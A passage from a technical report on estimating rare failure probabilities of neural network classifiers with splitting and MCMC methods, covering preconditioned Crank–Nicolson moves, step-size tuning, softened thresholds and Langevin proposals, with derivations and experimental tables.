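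The target distribution has a density proportional to exp(−Φ(x)) relative to the Gaussian, where Φ measures how badly x fits the data. A move from x to x′ is accepted with probability min(1, exp(Φ(x) − Φ(x′))), so the Gaussian part causes no rejections in any dimension, but Φ can still cause any number of them. In one example, which estimates a probability density from data, proposals with ρ = 0 were accepted 12 times in a million. With a step tuned to accept about 23% of proposals, pCN needed about 73 moves for the equivalent of one independent sample, compared with 894 for a sampler that updates coordinates one at a time.

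In splitting, the score test plays the role of Φ, with value 0 when the score is above the level and infinity when it is below. When Cotter and colleagues refine a grid, the extra coordinates describe finer detail, which the data do little to constrain. Moving from an MNIST classifier to an ImageNet classifier changes the classifier itself, and the extra pixels may well affect the score. Whether pCN slows down on larger images therefore depends on the network.

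### The cost of a high level

A linear score lets us calculate how much the score test reduces efficiency. This calculation is original to this report, so it includes every step. Let the score be x₁, the first Gaussian coordinate, and let the level be L. Because rotating the coordinates does not change pCN, the result holds for any linear score scaled to have variance 1.

The Gaussian density at L + e is exp(−Le − e²/2) times the density at L. For large L, the first term in the exponent dominates, so the excess x₁ − L of a particle above the level is roughly exponential with mean 1/L, and the particles lie in a thin layer just above the level.

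Shrinking x by the factor ρ lowers a score near L by about (1 − ρ)L. If this drop is much larger than the layer's thickness, 1/L, nearly every candidate falls below the level. Setting 1 − ρ = c/L², for some constant c, keeps the drop comparable to the thickness.

**The acceptance rate.** By the same reversibility argument as for the random walk, the acceptance rate is twice the probability that a candidate's score is higher than the current one. This happens when

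ξ₁ > x₁ √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

For large L, x₁ is close to L and 1 + ρ is close to 2, so the right side tends to √(c/2), and

acceptance rate → 2Φ(−√(c/2)),

where Φ is again the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

**The other coordinates.** An accepted move multiplies the correlation of x₂ with its starting value by ρ ≈ 1 − c/L², and a rejected move leaves it unchanged. After t moves the correlation is about

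exp(−2cΦ(−√(c/2)) t/L²).

The other coordinates therefore need on the order of L² moves to decorrelate from their starting values. The correlation decays fastest at c ≈ 2.83, where the acceptance rate is 23.4% and the correlation falls as exp(−0.66t/L²). This is the formula for the random walk on an unrestricted Gaussian, with L² in place of d.

The table gives the results for two probabilities. Its acceptance rates include the small corrections for finite L.

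| Probability above the level | L | c | ρ | Acceptance rate | Moves until x₂'s correlation with its start is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.36 | 1 | 0.975 | 47% | 260 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.36 | 2.83 | 0.930 | 22% | 200 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 14.93 | 1 | 0.9955 | 48% | 1,400 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 14.93 | 2.83 | 0.987 | 23% | 1,000 |

L² grows roughly like 2 log(1/p), from about 40 at p = 10⁻¹⁰ to about 223 at p = 10⁻⁵⁰. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, the random walk therefore needs about 19 times as many moves as pCN on an MNIST image and about 3,700 times as many on an ImageNet photograph, even though the random-walk figures leave out the score test.

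Christer Borell proved in 1985 that, among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space gives the highest chance that a correlated copy of a point inside it also lies inside. The acceptance rate above, for the half-space x₁ > L, is therefore the highest that a network's failure region of the same probability can reach.

High dimension does not remove the need to shorten the step at higher levels, though a fixed step can be good enough for one problem. Guyader and colleagues kept s = 0.3 throughout their watermark runs and argued that shortening the step is unnecessary in high dimensions, since a region of tiny probability can still be very large. They called this a "blessing of dimensionality". But by Borell's theorem, a pCN move with s = 0.3 has an acceptance rate of at most about 33% at their final probability of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and at most about 3% at 10⁻⁵⁰, in any number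 of dimensions.

### Why a linear score hides slow coordinates

The score refreshes much faster than the other coordinates. With 1 − ρ = c/L², the noise added to x₁ has a standard deviation of about √(2c)/L, similar to the thickness of the layer above the level. At c = 1 the correlation between successive scores is about 0.72 for any large L, so 20 moves refresh the score almost completely.

After those 20 moves at p = 10⁻⁵⁰, however, every other coordinate still has a correlation of about 0.96 with its starting value. For a linear score, the estimate is accurate even if the particles are near-copies of one another in those coordinates, because the next level and the survivors depend only on x₁. The watermark problem is similar, because its score depends only on one coordinate and the length of the input. That may be part of why 20 moves were enough there, and it means that good results on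 such test problems are weak evidence of how well the method works on a neural network.

A slight curvature is enough to bring the slow coordinates into play. Keep L = 14.93 and change the score to

x₁ + (x₂² + … + x₂₁²)/(4L).

Each of the 20 new terms typically adds less than 0.02 to a score of about 15. Together, though, they raise the probability of exceeding L from 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, because inputs with large values of x₂ to x₂₁ can reach L with a smaller x₁. Among inputs that exceed L, x₂ to x₂₁ have about twice their original variance.

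Suppose a run has only two or three particles, and its moves refresh x₁ but hardly change the other coordinates. The sum x₂² + … + x₂₁² stays near its initial value of about 20 instead of rising to nearly 40. The run estimates the probability at around 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁸, a sixth of the true value, even though the scores mix well at every level. A larger population would reduce this error because some of its initial particles would have large sums, but only the moves can produce values that the initial particles lack.

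Curvature in the opposite direction narrows the failure region and makes moves harder to accept. Papaioannou and colleagues tested this in 100 dimensions by subtracting κv²/2 from a linear score, where v is one standard Gaussian direction. If κ = 10 and the linear part has to exceed 4, v has a standard deviation of about 0.16 among points above the level, while pCN at ρ = 0.8 adds noise with standard deviation 0.6. In their runs, matching each coordinate's step size to the spread of the seeds reduced the error compared with using one step size for all coordinates, and the benefit grew with κ.

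### The conditional distribution in many dimensions

Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Rare Events in High Dimensions*, extend the thin-layer picture to curved boundaries and non-Gaussian distributions. The most likely point of the rare region lies on its boundary, and they approximate the boundary near that point by a quadratic surface. A sample from the conditional distribution is then approximately a Gaussian position along the boundary plus an independent exponential height above it. In the half-space, the height is the excess x₁ − L, which pCN refreshes quickly. The position along the boundary consists of the other coordinates, which take on the order of L² moves to refresh.

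For a standard Gaussian, their rarity parameter λ is L², where L is the distance from the origin to the most likely point. The total variation error, the largest error in the probability of any event, is at most a multiple of d/√λ. Their formula for the rare probability has a relative error of order d²/λ, and they construct an example where the error is that large. In general, the approximation is therefore accurate only when d² is much smaller than L².

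Image classifiers are very far from this regime. For an MNIST image at p = 10⁻¹⁰, d²/L² is about 15,000. In one of their examples, the boundary is flat except for a fourth-order term, and the first correction to the probability is −(d² + 2d + 24)/(24λ). For d = 784 and λ = 40, this correction is about −640, compared with a leading term of 1.

The error bounds also contain factors that depend on the curvature and higher derivatives of the boundary, and these can be small. A flat boundary, such as that of a half-space, is not a problem in any dimension. The simple picture can therefore hold for a network with thousands of inputs if its decision boundary is nearly flat around the most likely failure, but there is no theoretical reason to expect this of a given network. In the example with 20 curved coordinates, the leading formula gives a probability of 1.02 × 10⁻⁴⁷, about 20% too high.

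### Two particles and a critical probability

Tit and colleagues introduced pCN to neural networks in 2021, combining it with the Last Particle algorithm. Their method tests whether the failure probability p is below a critical value pc chosen by the user. The algorithm makes at most m replacements. If a particle reaches a positive score before this limit, the network fails the test, and the particle is a counterexample. Otherwise, the method certifies the network for that input.

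The limit m on the number of replacements comes from the Poisson distribution which that number follows in the ideal algorithm. With N = 2 particles and pc = 10⁻¹⁰, a network whose failure probability equals pc would need 46 replacements on average, and setting m = 64 keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it at 1%. For pc = 10⁻³⁰, the limit is 167. Each replacement takes t network calls, so the total number of calls grows only with log(1/pc).

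The 1% guarantee assumes that every replacement is an independent draw from the conditional distribution. To relate this to the real algorithm, Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of −log π0(h > Lm), where Lm is the level after m replacements, approaches its ideal gamma distribution exponentially fast as t grows. The result assumes that the proposal density has a single positive lower bound for all current inputs x and all step sizes s above some minimum. The proof uses a coupling argument, in which every move has at least a fixed probability of landing at a point that does not depend on x, so each move gives the chain another chance to become independent of its starting point.

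Tit and colleagues write that their proposals satisfy the assumption, but pCN does not satisfy it on the whole Gaussian space. From x, pCN proposes points around ρx. For any fixed target z, the proposal density falls to zero as x moves towards infinity, so no positive lower bound can hold for all x. The assumption could hold if the inputs were confined to a bounded region, but the bound would still be tiny in high dimensions. For two typical, unrelated inputs with 784 coordinates and ρ = 0.975, the density of proposing one from the other is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ times its density under π0. A convergence rate based on such a number is useless for judging the effect of 40 moves. This is a weakness of the proof more than of the move, since without a score test, 200 moves at this ρ would reduce each coordinate's correlation with its starting value to under 1%.

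### What the 2021 experiments found

Tit and colleagues first tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks in place of a two-gigabyte table of manoeuvres. Each network has five safety properties, which gives 225 cases. They set N = 2, t = 40 and pc = 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared their method with the verifier ERAN in a mode that can in principle settle every case.

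| | ERAN certified | ERAN did not certify | ERAN's solver reported "infeasible" | ERAN timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting certified | 107 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting did not certify | 0 | 103 | 4 | 0 |

The two methods agreed on 210 of the 219 cases that ERAN settled. Splitting certified every case that ERAN had certified, as any sampler must. It also gave an answer in the six cases that ERAN left open. Four of these answers are conclusive because they come with a counterexample, and the other two are statistical.

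Tit and colleagues count the nine cases that only splitting certified as false positives and attribute them to a critical probability that was still not low enough. That would require extremely small failure regions. The networks have five inputs, and if these are uniform over a box, a region of probability 10⁻⁵⁰ has the volume of a cube whose sides are 10⁻¹⁰ of the box's width. Chains that got stuck before reaching a larger failure region would produce the same result. All decisions were identical in ten repeated runs, which is consistent with both explanations.

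The image tests used uniform noise of up to ε per pixel, transformed to Gaussian coordinates. On MNIST, Tit and colleagues tested four networks with t = 40 and pc = 10⁻³⁵. They compared the results with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can prove robustness but may fail to do so even when an image is robust. On ImageNet, they tested MobileNet and ResNet50 on 100 images each, with t = 20 and pc = 10⁻¹⁵, and had no verifier for comparison.

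| Networks | ε | Certified by splitting | Proved by DeepPoly | Average network calls per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four networks | 0.015 | 99% | 82% | – |
| | 0.03 | 97% | 62% | – |
| | 0.06 | 93% | 28% | – |
| | 0.1 | 85% | 22% | – |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | – | 1,388 |
| | 0.03 | 64% | – | 1,274 |
| | 0.06 | 50% | – | 1,037 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.02 | 81% | – | 1,537 |
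| | 0.03 | 71% | – | 1,434 |
| | 0.06 | 59% | – | 1,160 |

Splitting took about one second on MNIST, compared with six to nine seconds for DeepPoly. It took 15 to 21 seconds per image on MobileNet and 26 to 34 seconds on ResNet50. Splitting was faster with larger ε because the particles reached a failure sooner.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, splitting certified 85% of the images and DeepPoly proved 22% robust. The difference can include robust images that DeepPoly could not prove robust, images whose failures have probability below 10⁻³⁵, and images whose failures the chains missed. The experiment does not show how many images are in each group, and neither do the repeated runs, which always gave the same decision on a given image.

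The advantage of pCN is clearest in the ImageNet runs, where a random walk tuned for 150,528 dimensions would barely have changed an image in 20 moves. If the score were linear in the Gaussian coordinates, 20 pCN moves with c = 1 at the 10⁻¹⁵ level would make the score nearly independent of its starting value, while coordinates that don't affect the score would keep a correlation of about 0.86 with theirs. A line of descent goes through dozens of replacements as the level rises, so the last particle can still end up far from its ancestor. But just after each replacement, the only two particles in the run would be similar images.

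## Choosing the step size and the number of moves

With every kernel described so far, the user must choose the step size and the number of moves per particle. If the steps are very small, almost every candidate clears the level but is nearly identical to the old input. Very large steps put most candidates below the level, so the particle remains an exact copy of its seed. Metropolis and colleagues warned of both problems in the 1953 paper that introduced their algorithm, as Zuev and colleagues recall.

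### Jump distance

A common way to score a step size is the expected squared jump distance, the average of |xnew − xold|² over one move in equilibrium. A rejected candidate counts as a jump of zero. For a single coordinate, the expected squared jump distance equals 2(1 − r) times the coordinate's variance, where r is the correlation between successive states, so the step size that maximises this distance also minimises r. *Adaptive Tuning Of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Within Sequential Monte Carlo* (Buchholz, Chopin and Jacob, 2018) uses the expected squared jump distance to tune its moves.

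For pCN and a linear score, take a coordinate that does not affect the score. A candidate changes it by 2(1 − ρ) in mean square, and the chain accepts the candidate with some probability A, so

jump distance = 2(1 − ρ) × A.

The first factor is tiny when steps are small and the second is tiny when steps are large, so their product is largest in between. At high levels, with 1 − ρ = c/L² as before, this maximum occurs at the 23.4% acceptance rate derived in the previous section.

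But the estimate of p depends directly on something else, namely whether each particle exceeds the next level. Suppose one particle in ten does. If scores are measured from the current level in units of 1/L, the next level is at log 10 ≈ 2.3, which we call b. A particle above b drops below it in one move with probability

u = Φ((b − c)/√(2c)) + 10Φ(−(b + c)/√(2c)) − 2Φ(−√(c/2)),

and the correlation between successive above-or-below outcomes is 1 − u/0.9. The table compares this correlation with two other measures of movement.

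| Acceptance rate | Correlation of "above the next level" | Correlation of the score | Jump of other coordinates, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.97 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 69% |
| 44% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 97% |
| 23% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 82% |

The best acceptance rate is about 45% for the above-or-below outcome, 35% for the score and 23% for everything else. Performance changes fairly little near each of these rates, so hitting the exact target matters much less than avoiding very low or very high acceptance rates.

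### Acceptance-rate targets

Papaioannou and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate of 44% for pCN. They argue that when the density test never rejects, acceptance depends only on the score, so the chain behaves like a one-dimensional sampler, for which 44% is known to be optimal in the Gaussian case. In their tests with one linear and two curved scores in 100 dimensions, the most efficient rates were close to 44%. The first column of the table is consistent with their recommendation.

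For the component-wise algorithm, Zuev and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate between 30% and 50%. In their tests, the error was sensitive to the spread but hardly changed with the acceptance rate near its best value. Their procedure uses a spread of 1 for the first few chains, then reduces it for the next few if the acceptance rate was below 30% and increases it if the rate was above 50%.

Both recommendations aim to reduce the correlation of the above-or-below outcome. On a neural network, coordinates that move slowly can also affect the estimate, as the curved example in the previous section showed. An acceptance rate near 30% therefore looks like a better compromise for networks, because it raises the outcome's correlation only slightly and moves the other coordinates almost as fast as possible.

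Gradient-based moves have higher target acceptance rates, about 57% for Langevin moves and 65% to 90% for Hamiltonian ones. These figures come from smooth densities and may not hold when most rejections happen at a threshold. The random walk's optimal rate similarly fell from 23.4% to 13.5% in a box with hard walls.

*Optimality conditions for MCMC in rare event risk analysis* (2026) replaces such rules of thumb with a general theory for finding the settings that minimise the correlation between successive samples. It expresses this correlation through a new quantity, the failure mixing rate, and derives the rate's first two derivatives with respect to the settings, using the gradient of the response (the score, for a network). In principle, a setting where the first derivative is zero is a candidate for the best one, and the second derivative shows whether it is a maximum or a minimum. The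 paper applies the theory to conditional sampling, which is the same algorithm as pCN, with linear and nonlinear responses, many dimensions and several failure modes. Backpropagation would supply the gradients for a network, but the paper lists several theoretical and computational questions as open.

### Adaptive scaling, step by step

Papaioannou and colleagues adjust the steps during the run. With 1,000 particles and a tenth of them kept at each level, there are 100 seeds, and one level works as follows:

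1. Choose a starting step σ0i for each coordinate i, either 1 for all of them or the standard deviation of that coordinate among the seeds.
2. Shuffle the seeds and divide them into groups of 10 to 20.
3. For the current group, set σi = min(λσ0i, 1) and ρi = √(1 − σi²), where λ is a common scale factor. Run the group's chains with these values.
4. Measure the group's acceptance rate A and update the scale by log λnew = log λ + (A − 0.44)/√k, where k is the number of the group. Go on to the next group.

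The first level starts at λ = 0.6, and each later level starts from the final λ of the previous level. If all σ0i are 1, λ = 0.6 gives ρ = 0.8. If the first group then accepts only 20% of its candidates, λ falls to 0.47 and the second group uses ρ = 0.88. The divisor √k makes the corrections smaller as the level proceeds.

The seeds' standard deviation in each coordinate indicates how strongly that coordinate affects the score. Steps are short in coordinates with a strong effect, where the standard deviation is small, and can be long in coordinates with no effect, where it stays near 1.

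The method had four test problems:

- a linear score in 100 dimensions;
- the sum of 100 exponential variables, with failure either above a high threshold or below a low one;
- a linear score with a quadratic term in two of its 100 variables;
- a diffusion equation whose random coefficient depends on 200 Gaussian variables.

Adaptive scaling had a lower coefficient of variation than both pCN at a fixed ρ = 0.8 and the component-wise algorithm with standard deviation 1. On the linear score, the advantage was largest for small failure probabilities, because at larger ones the fixed settings were already close to optimal. With the exponential sums, adaptation helped more when failure meant a low sum. Such gains are modest, judging by Zuev and colleagues' results for the best spreads. Such tuning makes a working sampler more efficient without extra network calls, but it does not make a failing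 sampler work well.

Separate steps for each coordinate are harder to justify on images. A standard deviation estimated from 100 independent seeds has an error of about 7%. If 784 pixels contribute equally to a linear score, conditioning on a high level changes each pixel's standard deviation by less than 0.1%, so the estimated differences between pixels would be almost entirely noise. Papaioannou and colleagues themselves prefer a common step when all variables have similar influence. When seeds share ancestors, a pixel that happens to vary little among them will also get short steps, which keeps its variation small.

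They also describe a version that uses the seeds' full covariance matrix, but only for low or moderate dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and a covariance matrix estimated from 100 seeds has rank at most 99.

### How many moves?

Tit and colleagues adjust the pCN step s based on the algorithm's past behaviour to keep the rejection rate roughly constant. They then make the number of moves t approximately inversely proportional to that rate. Taken literally, this rule gives fewer moves to a chain that rejects more often, when it should give more. This hardly matters in practice because the rate barely changes, so t is effectively constant.

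With a constant t, the chain covers less distance at higher levels, because s has to shrink to keep the rejection rate steady. If the chain accepts half of its candidates on a linear score, 40 moves reduce the correlation of the other coordinates with their starting values to roughly 0.4 at the 10⁻⁵ level, but only to about 0.9 at 10⁻³⁵. Increasing t in proportion to log(1/p), using the running estimate of p, would compensate for this. The total number of calls would then grow as the square of log(1/p), which is still far slower than 1/p.

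Buchholz and colleagues use the particles to choose the number of moves. After each round of moves, they compute for every coordinate j the correlation between the old and new values of xj + xj² across the particles, and multiply these correlations over the rounds. They stop when the product has fallen below 0.1 for at least 90% of the coordinates. On the linear score at p = 10⁻¹⁰ with the best step size, this rule would stop after about 90 moves, when a typical coordinate still has a correlation of about 0.25 with its starting value. The squared term explains most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.25, because its correlation with its starting value decays twice as fast. The product can also understate the remaining correlation if a coordinate has a fast and a slow component. Correlating xj directly with its starting value would avoid both problems.

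In their tests on a Gaussian target, the rule did about as well as a fixed number of moves equal to the rule's average. It did worse on a heavy-tailed target, and they suggest a large, fixed number of moves for such targets.

### How tuning can break invariance

A kernel with any fixed step size leaves the conditional distribution invariant, but a rule that picks the step size from the particle's current position may not. Suppose two inputs a and b are equally likely. A chain that switches between them with probability 1/2 is reversible, and so is one that switches with probability 1/10. But if the tuning rule uses 1/2 at a and 1/10 at b, the chain is five times as likely to leave a as to leave b, so in the long run it spends five sixths of its time at b.

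Tuning a chain using its own acceptance record carries the same risk, because the record depends on where the chain has been. The random walk of Webb and colleagues, which gives each chain its own radius, has this risk. The harm from such a violation varies by case but can be substantial. Papaioannou and colleagues tested an older algorithm that redraws each proposal until it passes the density test and is therefore only approximately reversible. Its bias tended to grow as the number of variables increased and failures became rarer.

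There are several remedies:

- **Change the step only between chains.** Zuev and colleagues keep the spread constant within each chain. Papaioannou and colleagues do the same with each group, and also shuffle the seeds. Without the shuffle, seeds sorted by score would get step sizes related to their position, and the estimate could be biased even with many particles.
- **Adapt between levels only.** The acceptance rate at one level sets the step for the next, and all particles use the same step.
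- **Freeze after a pilot run.** Trial moves determine the settings, the program discards them, and the real moves start again from the original particles.

None of these makes the settings completely independent of the particles, because both come from the same population. With many particles, the settings hardly depend on any one of them, so the remaining bias should be small. That argument doesn't apply to a Last Particle run with N = 2. The cleanest solution is to do a complete pilot run that records the levels and step sizes, then a fresh run that keeps both fixed. This takes about twice as many network calls.

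### Tuning gradient-based moves

Hamiltonian moves follow the gradient along a simulated trajectory, so they need a step length and a number of steps. Buchholz and colleagues tuned both inside particle samplers for Bayesian statistics. Like splitting and subset simulation, these samplers copy and move a population, but they go from the prior to the posterior through a series of smooth distributions. Buchholz and colleagues scored each pair of settings by its squared jump distance, multiplied by the acceptance probability and divided by the number of steps, since each step requires computing a gradient.

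They compared two schemes. The first, adapted from Fearnhead and Taylor (2013), passes the settings that scored well at one stage to the next with small random changes. The second makes a pilot run at every stage, in which all particles try random settings. The program discards the trial trajectories, then moves the particles using settings drawn according to their scores in the pilot run. The pilot run also caps the step length so that about 90% of proposals should be accepted.

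On a regression problem with 95 coefficients, both schemes finished within 45 minutes, while random-walk and Langevin samplers had not finished after 48 hours. The pilot run gave steadier estimates of the normalising constant on this problem, but inherited settings did better on a spatial model with up to 16,384 dimensions. Pilot runs seem safer when the target changes abruptly from one stage to the next, as it might when splitting enters a new part of the failure region. Neither scheme solved the problem of separate regions, because every sampler tended to collapse onto one peak of a two-peaked target above 20 dimensions.

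Jump distance can also reward the wrong kind of movement. A chain that keeps jumping from x to −x has a huge jump distance but never changes its distance from the centre. The ChEES criterion measures that change instead:

ChEES = ¼ E[(|x′ − m|² − |x − m|²)²],

where m is the mean and x′ the proposed point. Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating the ChEES Criterion into Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, used 1,000 particles to adjust the trajectory length by gradient ascent on this criterion, then froze it after a warm-up. Most variants still varied individual trajectories at random around the frozen length.

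They compared the method with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which extends each trajectory until it starts to turn back. On a credit-scoring regression, NUTS needed 1,952 gradient evaluations per particle and iteration, while ChEES with random variation needed between 4 and 187. NUTS performed slightly better on the task. The variants with the fewest evaluations did noticeably worse, so the gradient count alone is not enough to choose between variants.

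Millard and colleagues' method would need changes for splitting. They still set the step length by hand for each problem. They also corrected with weights instead of an accept-reject step, and in splitting every particle that ended below the level would get a weight of zero.

### Many particles or many moves?

Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the particles survive each level, and the budget is about 900,000 network calls. The estimate is then a product of ten factors, and the run has nine rounds of moves, so N × t must be about 100,000.

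For a linear score, ten moves make the scores of copied particles almost independent, and the coefficient of variation with N particles is then about √(10 × 0.9/(0.1N)) = √(90/N). Further moves reduce it little, but adding particles continues to reduce it.

Suppose that at the 10⁻⁵ level, half of the conditional distribution lies in a second region that no particle has entered, and that this share stays the same for five rounds of moves. All failures lie in the second region, and one move in 10,000 crosses from either region to the other. Every way of dividing the budget produces about ten crossings in the first round, but ten crossings move a larger share of the population when there are fewer particles. After five rounds of t moves per particle, the share in the second region is ½(1 − exp(−10t/10,000)) instead of ½, and the estimate is too low by the same ratio.

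| Particles N | Moves t | Random error, linear score | Typical estimate with a second region, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 95% | 63% |

The last column leaves out random error, which would be large with 100 particles. Long chains also take more time on a graphics processor, because 10,000 particles can move in parallel but 1,000 moves must run in sequence.

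Repeated runs would not reveal this shortfall, because ten runs with 10,000 particles and 10 moves could all produce counterexamples and still give similar estimates of the failure probability that are about 100 times too small. It is therefore safer to increase t until the estimate stops rising, and then use the rest of the budget for particles.

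## Softened thresholds and Langevin moves with network gradients

Backpropagation gives the direction in which an input's score rises fastest, and none of the moves described so far use it. A Langevin move would seem the natural way to do so, since it drifts along the gradient of the target's log-density and adds noise. With a hard threshold, however, that gradient contains nothing about the network. Above a level L the conditional density is π0(x) divided by a constant, so for Gaussian inputs

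∇ log πL(x) = ∇ log π0(x) = −x.

The density drops to zero at the level and has no gradient there. A Langevin move with step s would therefore propose (1 − s²/2)x + sξ, which for small s is almost the pCN proposal. This proposal pulls the particle towards the origin, where scores are usually lower, and the network affects the move only through the score test.

### A weight instead of a threshold

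The remedy is to soften the threshold. Let V(x) = max(0, −h(x)) be the amount by which a score falls short of failure, and let the intermediate distributions be

πβ(x) = π0(x) exp(−βV(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. At β = 0 this is the input distribution. As β rises, inputs far short of failure lose weight while failures keep all of theirs, and in the limit only failures remain. For an input short of failure, the gradient of the log-density is now −x + β∇h(x), so the network's gradient enters with strength β.

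The penalty can take other shapes. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for Rare Event Sampling* (Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues, 2026) squares the shortfall, which removes the corner at the threshold. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) keeps the penalty linear but rounds the corner, so that severe failures get somewhat more weight than marginal ones. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) uses a weight that levels off on both sides of the threshold. In the sign convention here, the weight is exp(ℓ tanh h(x)), where ℓ plays the role of β.

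### Recovering the failure probability

Changing the intermediate distributions does not change p, because V is zero on every failure. The share of failures under πβ is exactly p/Z(β), and Z(0) = 1, so for any schedule 0 = β0 < β1 < … < βK,

p = Z(β1)/Z(β0) × … × Z(βK)/Z(βK−1) × (share of failures under πβK).

Each ratio is an average over the previous distribution, namely the mean of exp(−(βk+1 − βk)V(x)) for x drawn from πβk. One stage then works like this:

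1. Give each particle the weight w = exp(−(βk+1 − βk)V(x)) and record the mean weight.
2. Draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Move each of them t times with a kernel that leaves the new distribution invariant.

After the last stage, the program multiplies the fraction of particles with h(x) > 0 by all the recorded means. This fraction uses the hard definition of failure, so the last β can be finite without biasing the result. If the weights were 1 above a level and 0 below it, the same three steps would be ordinary splitting.

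For example, suppose the score is linear, with h(x) = x₁ − 6.36, which gives p = 10⁻¹⁰. Below the failure threshold, the factor exp(βx₁) turns the standard Gaussian density of x₁ into a Gaussian centred at β, so raising β moves the population towards the threshold.

| β | Share of particles that are failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 7 | 16% |
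| 12.7 | 50% |

Suppose β rises from 0 to 7 in steps of 1, and the moves make the particles independent at each stage. The seven mean weights then contribute 8.8/N to the squared coefficient of variation of the estimate, and the final count contributes 5.2/N. With 1,000 particles, the coefficient of variation is about 12%, compared with 30% for hard levels at a survival rate of one tenth. The soft version does better because it uses every particle's score, not just whether it clears a level. However, a linear score suits this weighting unusually well, and other scores will gain less.

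The soft weights also depend on the scale of the score, so a schedule that suits one network may be far too steep for another. Hard levels avoid this problem because splitting depends only on how the particles rank, which stays the same when the score is replaced by any increasing function of it. Programs usually choose the next β from the particles, for example so that the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw² stays above a set fraction of N. In the linear example, the early steps of 1 in β reduce the effective sample size to 37% of N.

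### The Langevin proposal and its correction

The move comes from a continuous process called the Langevin diffusion. The University of Helsinki's *Chapter 13 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)* writes it as

dx = (σ²/2) ∇ log π(x) dt + σ dB,

where B is Brownian motion. The target π is stationary because two flows of probability cancel. The drift carries an amount π × (σ²/2)∇ log π = (σ²/2)∇π up the slope of the density, and the noise spreads the same amount back down.

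A computer has to take finite steps. For the softened target and an input short of failure, one step gives the proposal

z = x + (s²/2)(β∇h(x) − x) + sξ,

with s² in place of σ² times the time step. The drift has two parts, one towards higher scores and one back towards typical inputs. A finite step no longer preserves the target exactly, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule has to correct it. With μ(x) for the centre of the proposal, the chain accepts z with probability

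min(1, [πβ(z) exp(−|x − μ(z)|²/(2s²))] / [πβ(x) exp(−|z − μ(x)|²/(2s²))]).

The result is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA. The reverse proposal needs μ(z), so the program must compute the gradient at every candidate, including those it rejects. The gradient at x is already available from the previous move.

### Keeping the Gaussian part exact

As with the random walk, some of these rejections come from the Gaussian and have nothing to do with the network. The Crank–Nicolson trick removes them here too. Averaging the pull towards the origin over the old and new positions, and leaving the network's gradient at the old one, gives

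z = ρx + (1 − ρ)m(x) + √(1 − ρ²) ξ, with m(x) = −β∇V(x).

Cotter and colleagues derive this proposal alongside pCN. It is a pCN move that shrinks the input towards m(x) instead of the origin. To find the acceptance rule, multiply πβ(x) by the proposal density and drop every factor that stays the same when x and z swap. What remains is exp(−F(x, z)), where

F(x, z) = βV(x) − [m(x)·(z − ρx) − (1 − ρ)|m(x)|²/2] / (1 + ρ),

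and the chain accepts with probability min(1, exp(F(x, z) − F(z, x))). If β = 0, F vanishes and the move is plain pCN.

In the linear example, m(x) is the same vector for every input short of failure, and it points to the centre of the shifted Gaussian. This makes F symmetric for any two such inputs, so the chain accepts every move between them, whatever the step size. At β = 4, it accepts 99% of its candidates even with ρ = 0, which makes each candidate a fresh draw. Softening the threshold does not allow longer steps without the gradient. Plain pCN on the same softened target accepts 2Φ(−β√((1 − ρ)/2)) of its moves, which is the hard-threshold formula with β in place of the level. At β = 4, it takes about 70 moves for the other coordinates' correlation with their starting values to fall to 5%.

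The problem returns when the population reaches the threshold. V is flat on the failure side, so m(x) is zero there, and a failed particle proposes moves towards the origin. A candidate that enters the failure region would almost never propose the reverse move, so the correction rejects it. At β = 7 and ρ = 0, a failed particle leaves the failure region about once in 1,000 moves.

One fix is to keep the drift m(x) = β∇h(x) on both sides of the threshold. This is no longer the gradient of the target's log-density, but Metropolis–Hastings allows any proposal whose density is known, so the acceptance rule above stays valid with the new m. In the linear example, a failed particle then leaves the failure region on 26% of its moves. A weight that keeps rising for some distance beyond the threshold, as in *RADIUM* and the method of Cheng and Doostan, has a similar effect.

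### How it scales, and what a gradient costs

For a standard Gaussian target without any score, the logarithm of the Metropolis ratio is (|x|² − |z|²)/2 for the random walk and s²(|x|² − |z|²)/8 for the Langevin proposal. The second is smaller by a factor of s²/4, and the acceptance rates are

random walk ≈ 2Φ(−s√d/2), Langevin ≈ 2Φ(−s³√d/8).

With 784 dimensions and s = 0.3, the random walk accepts 0.003% of candidates and the Langevin move accepts 92%. To keep the acceptance rate steady as d grows, the Langevin step has to shrink only like d^(−1/6). The number of moves grows like 1/s², which is d^(1/3) for the Langevin move and d for the random walk. Roberts and Rosenthal proved the d^(1/3) law in 1998 and found that the best acceptance rate is 57.4%.

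| Images | Random-walk step | Langevin step | Moves until correlation with the start is 10%, random walk | Same, Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
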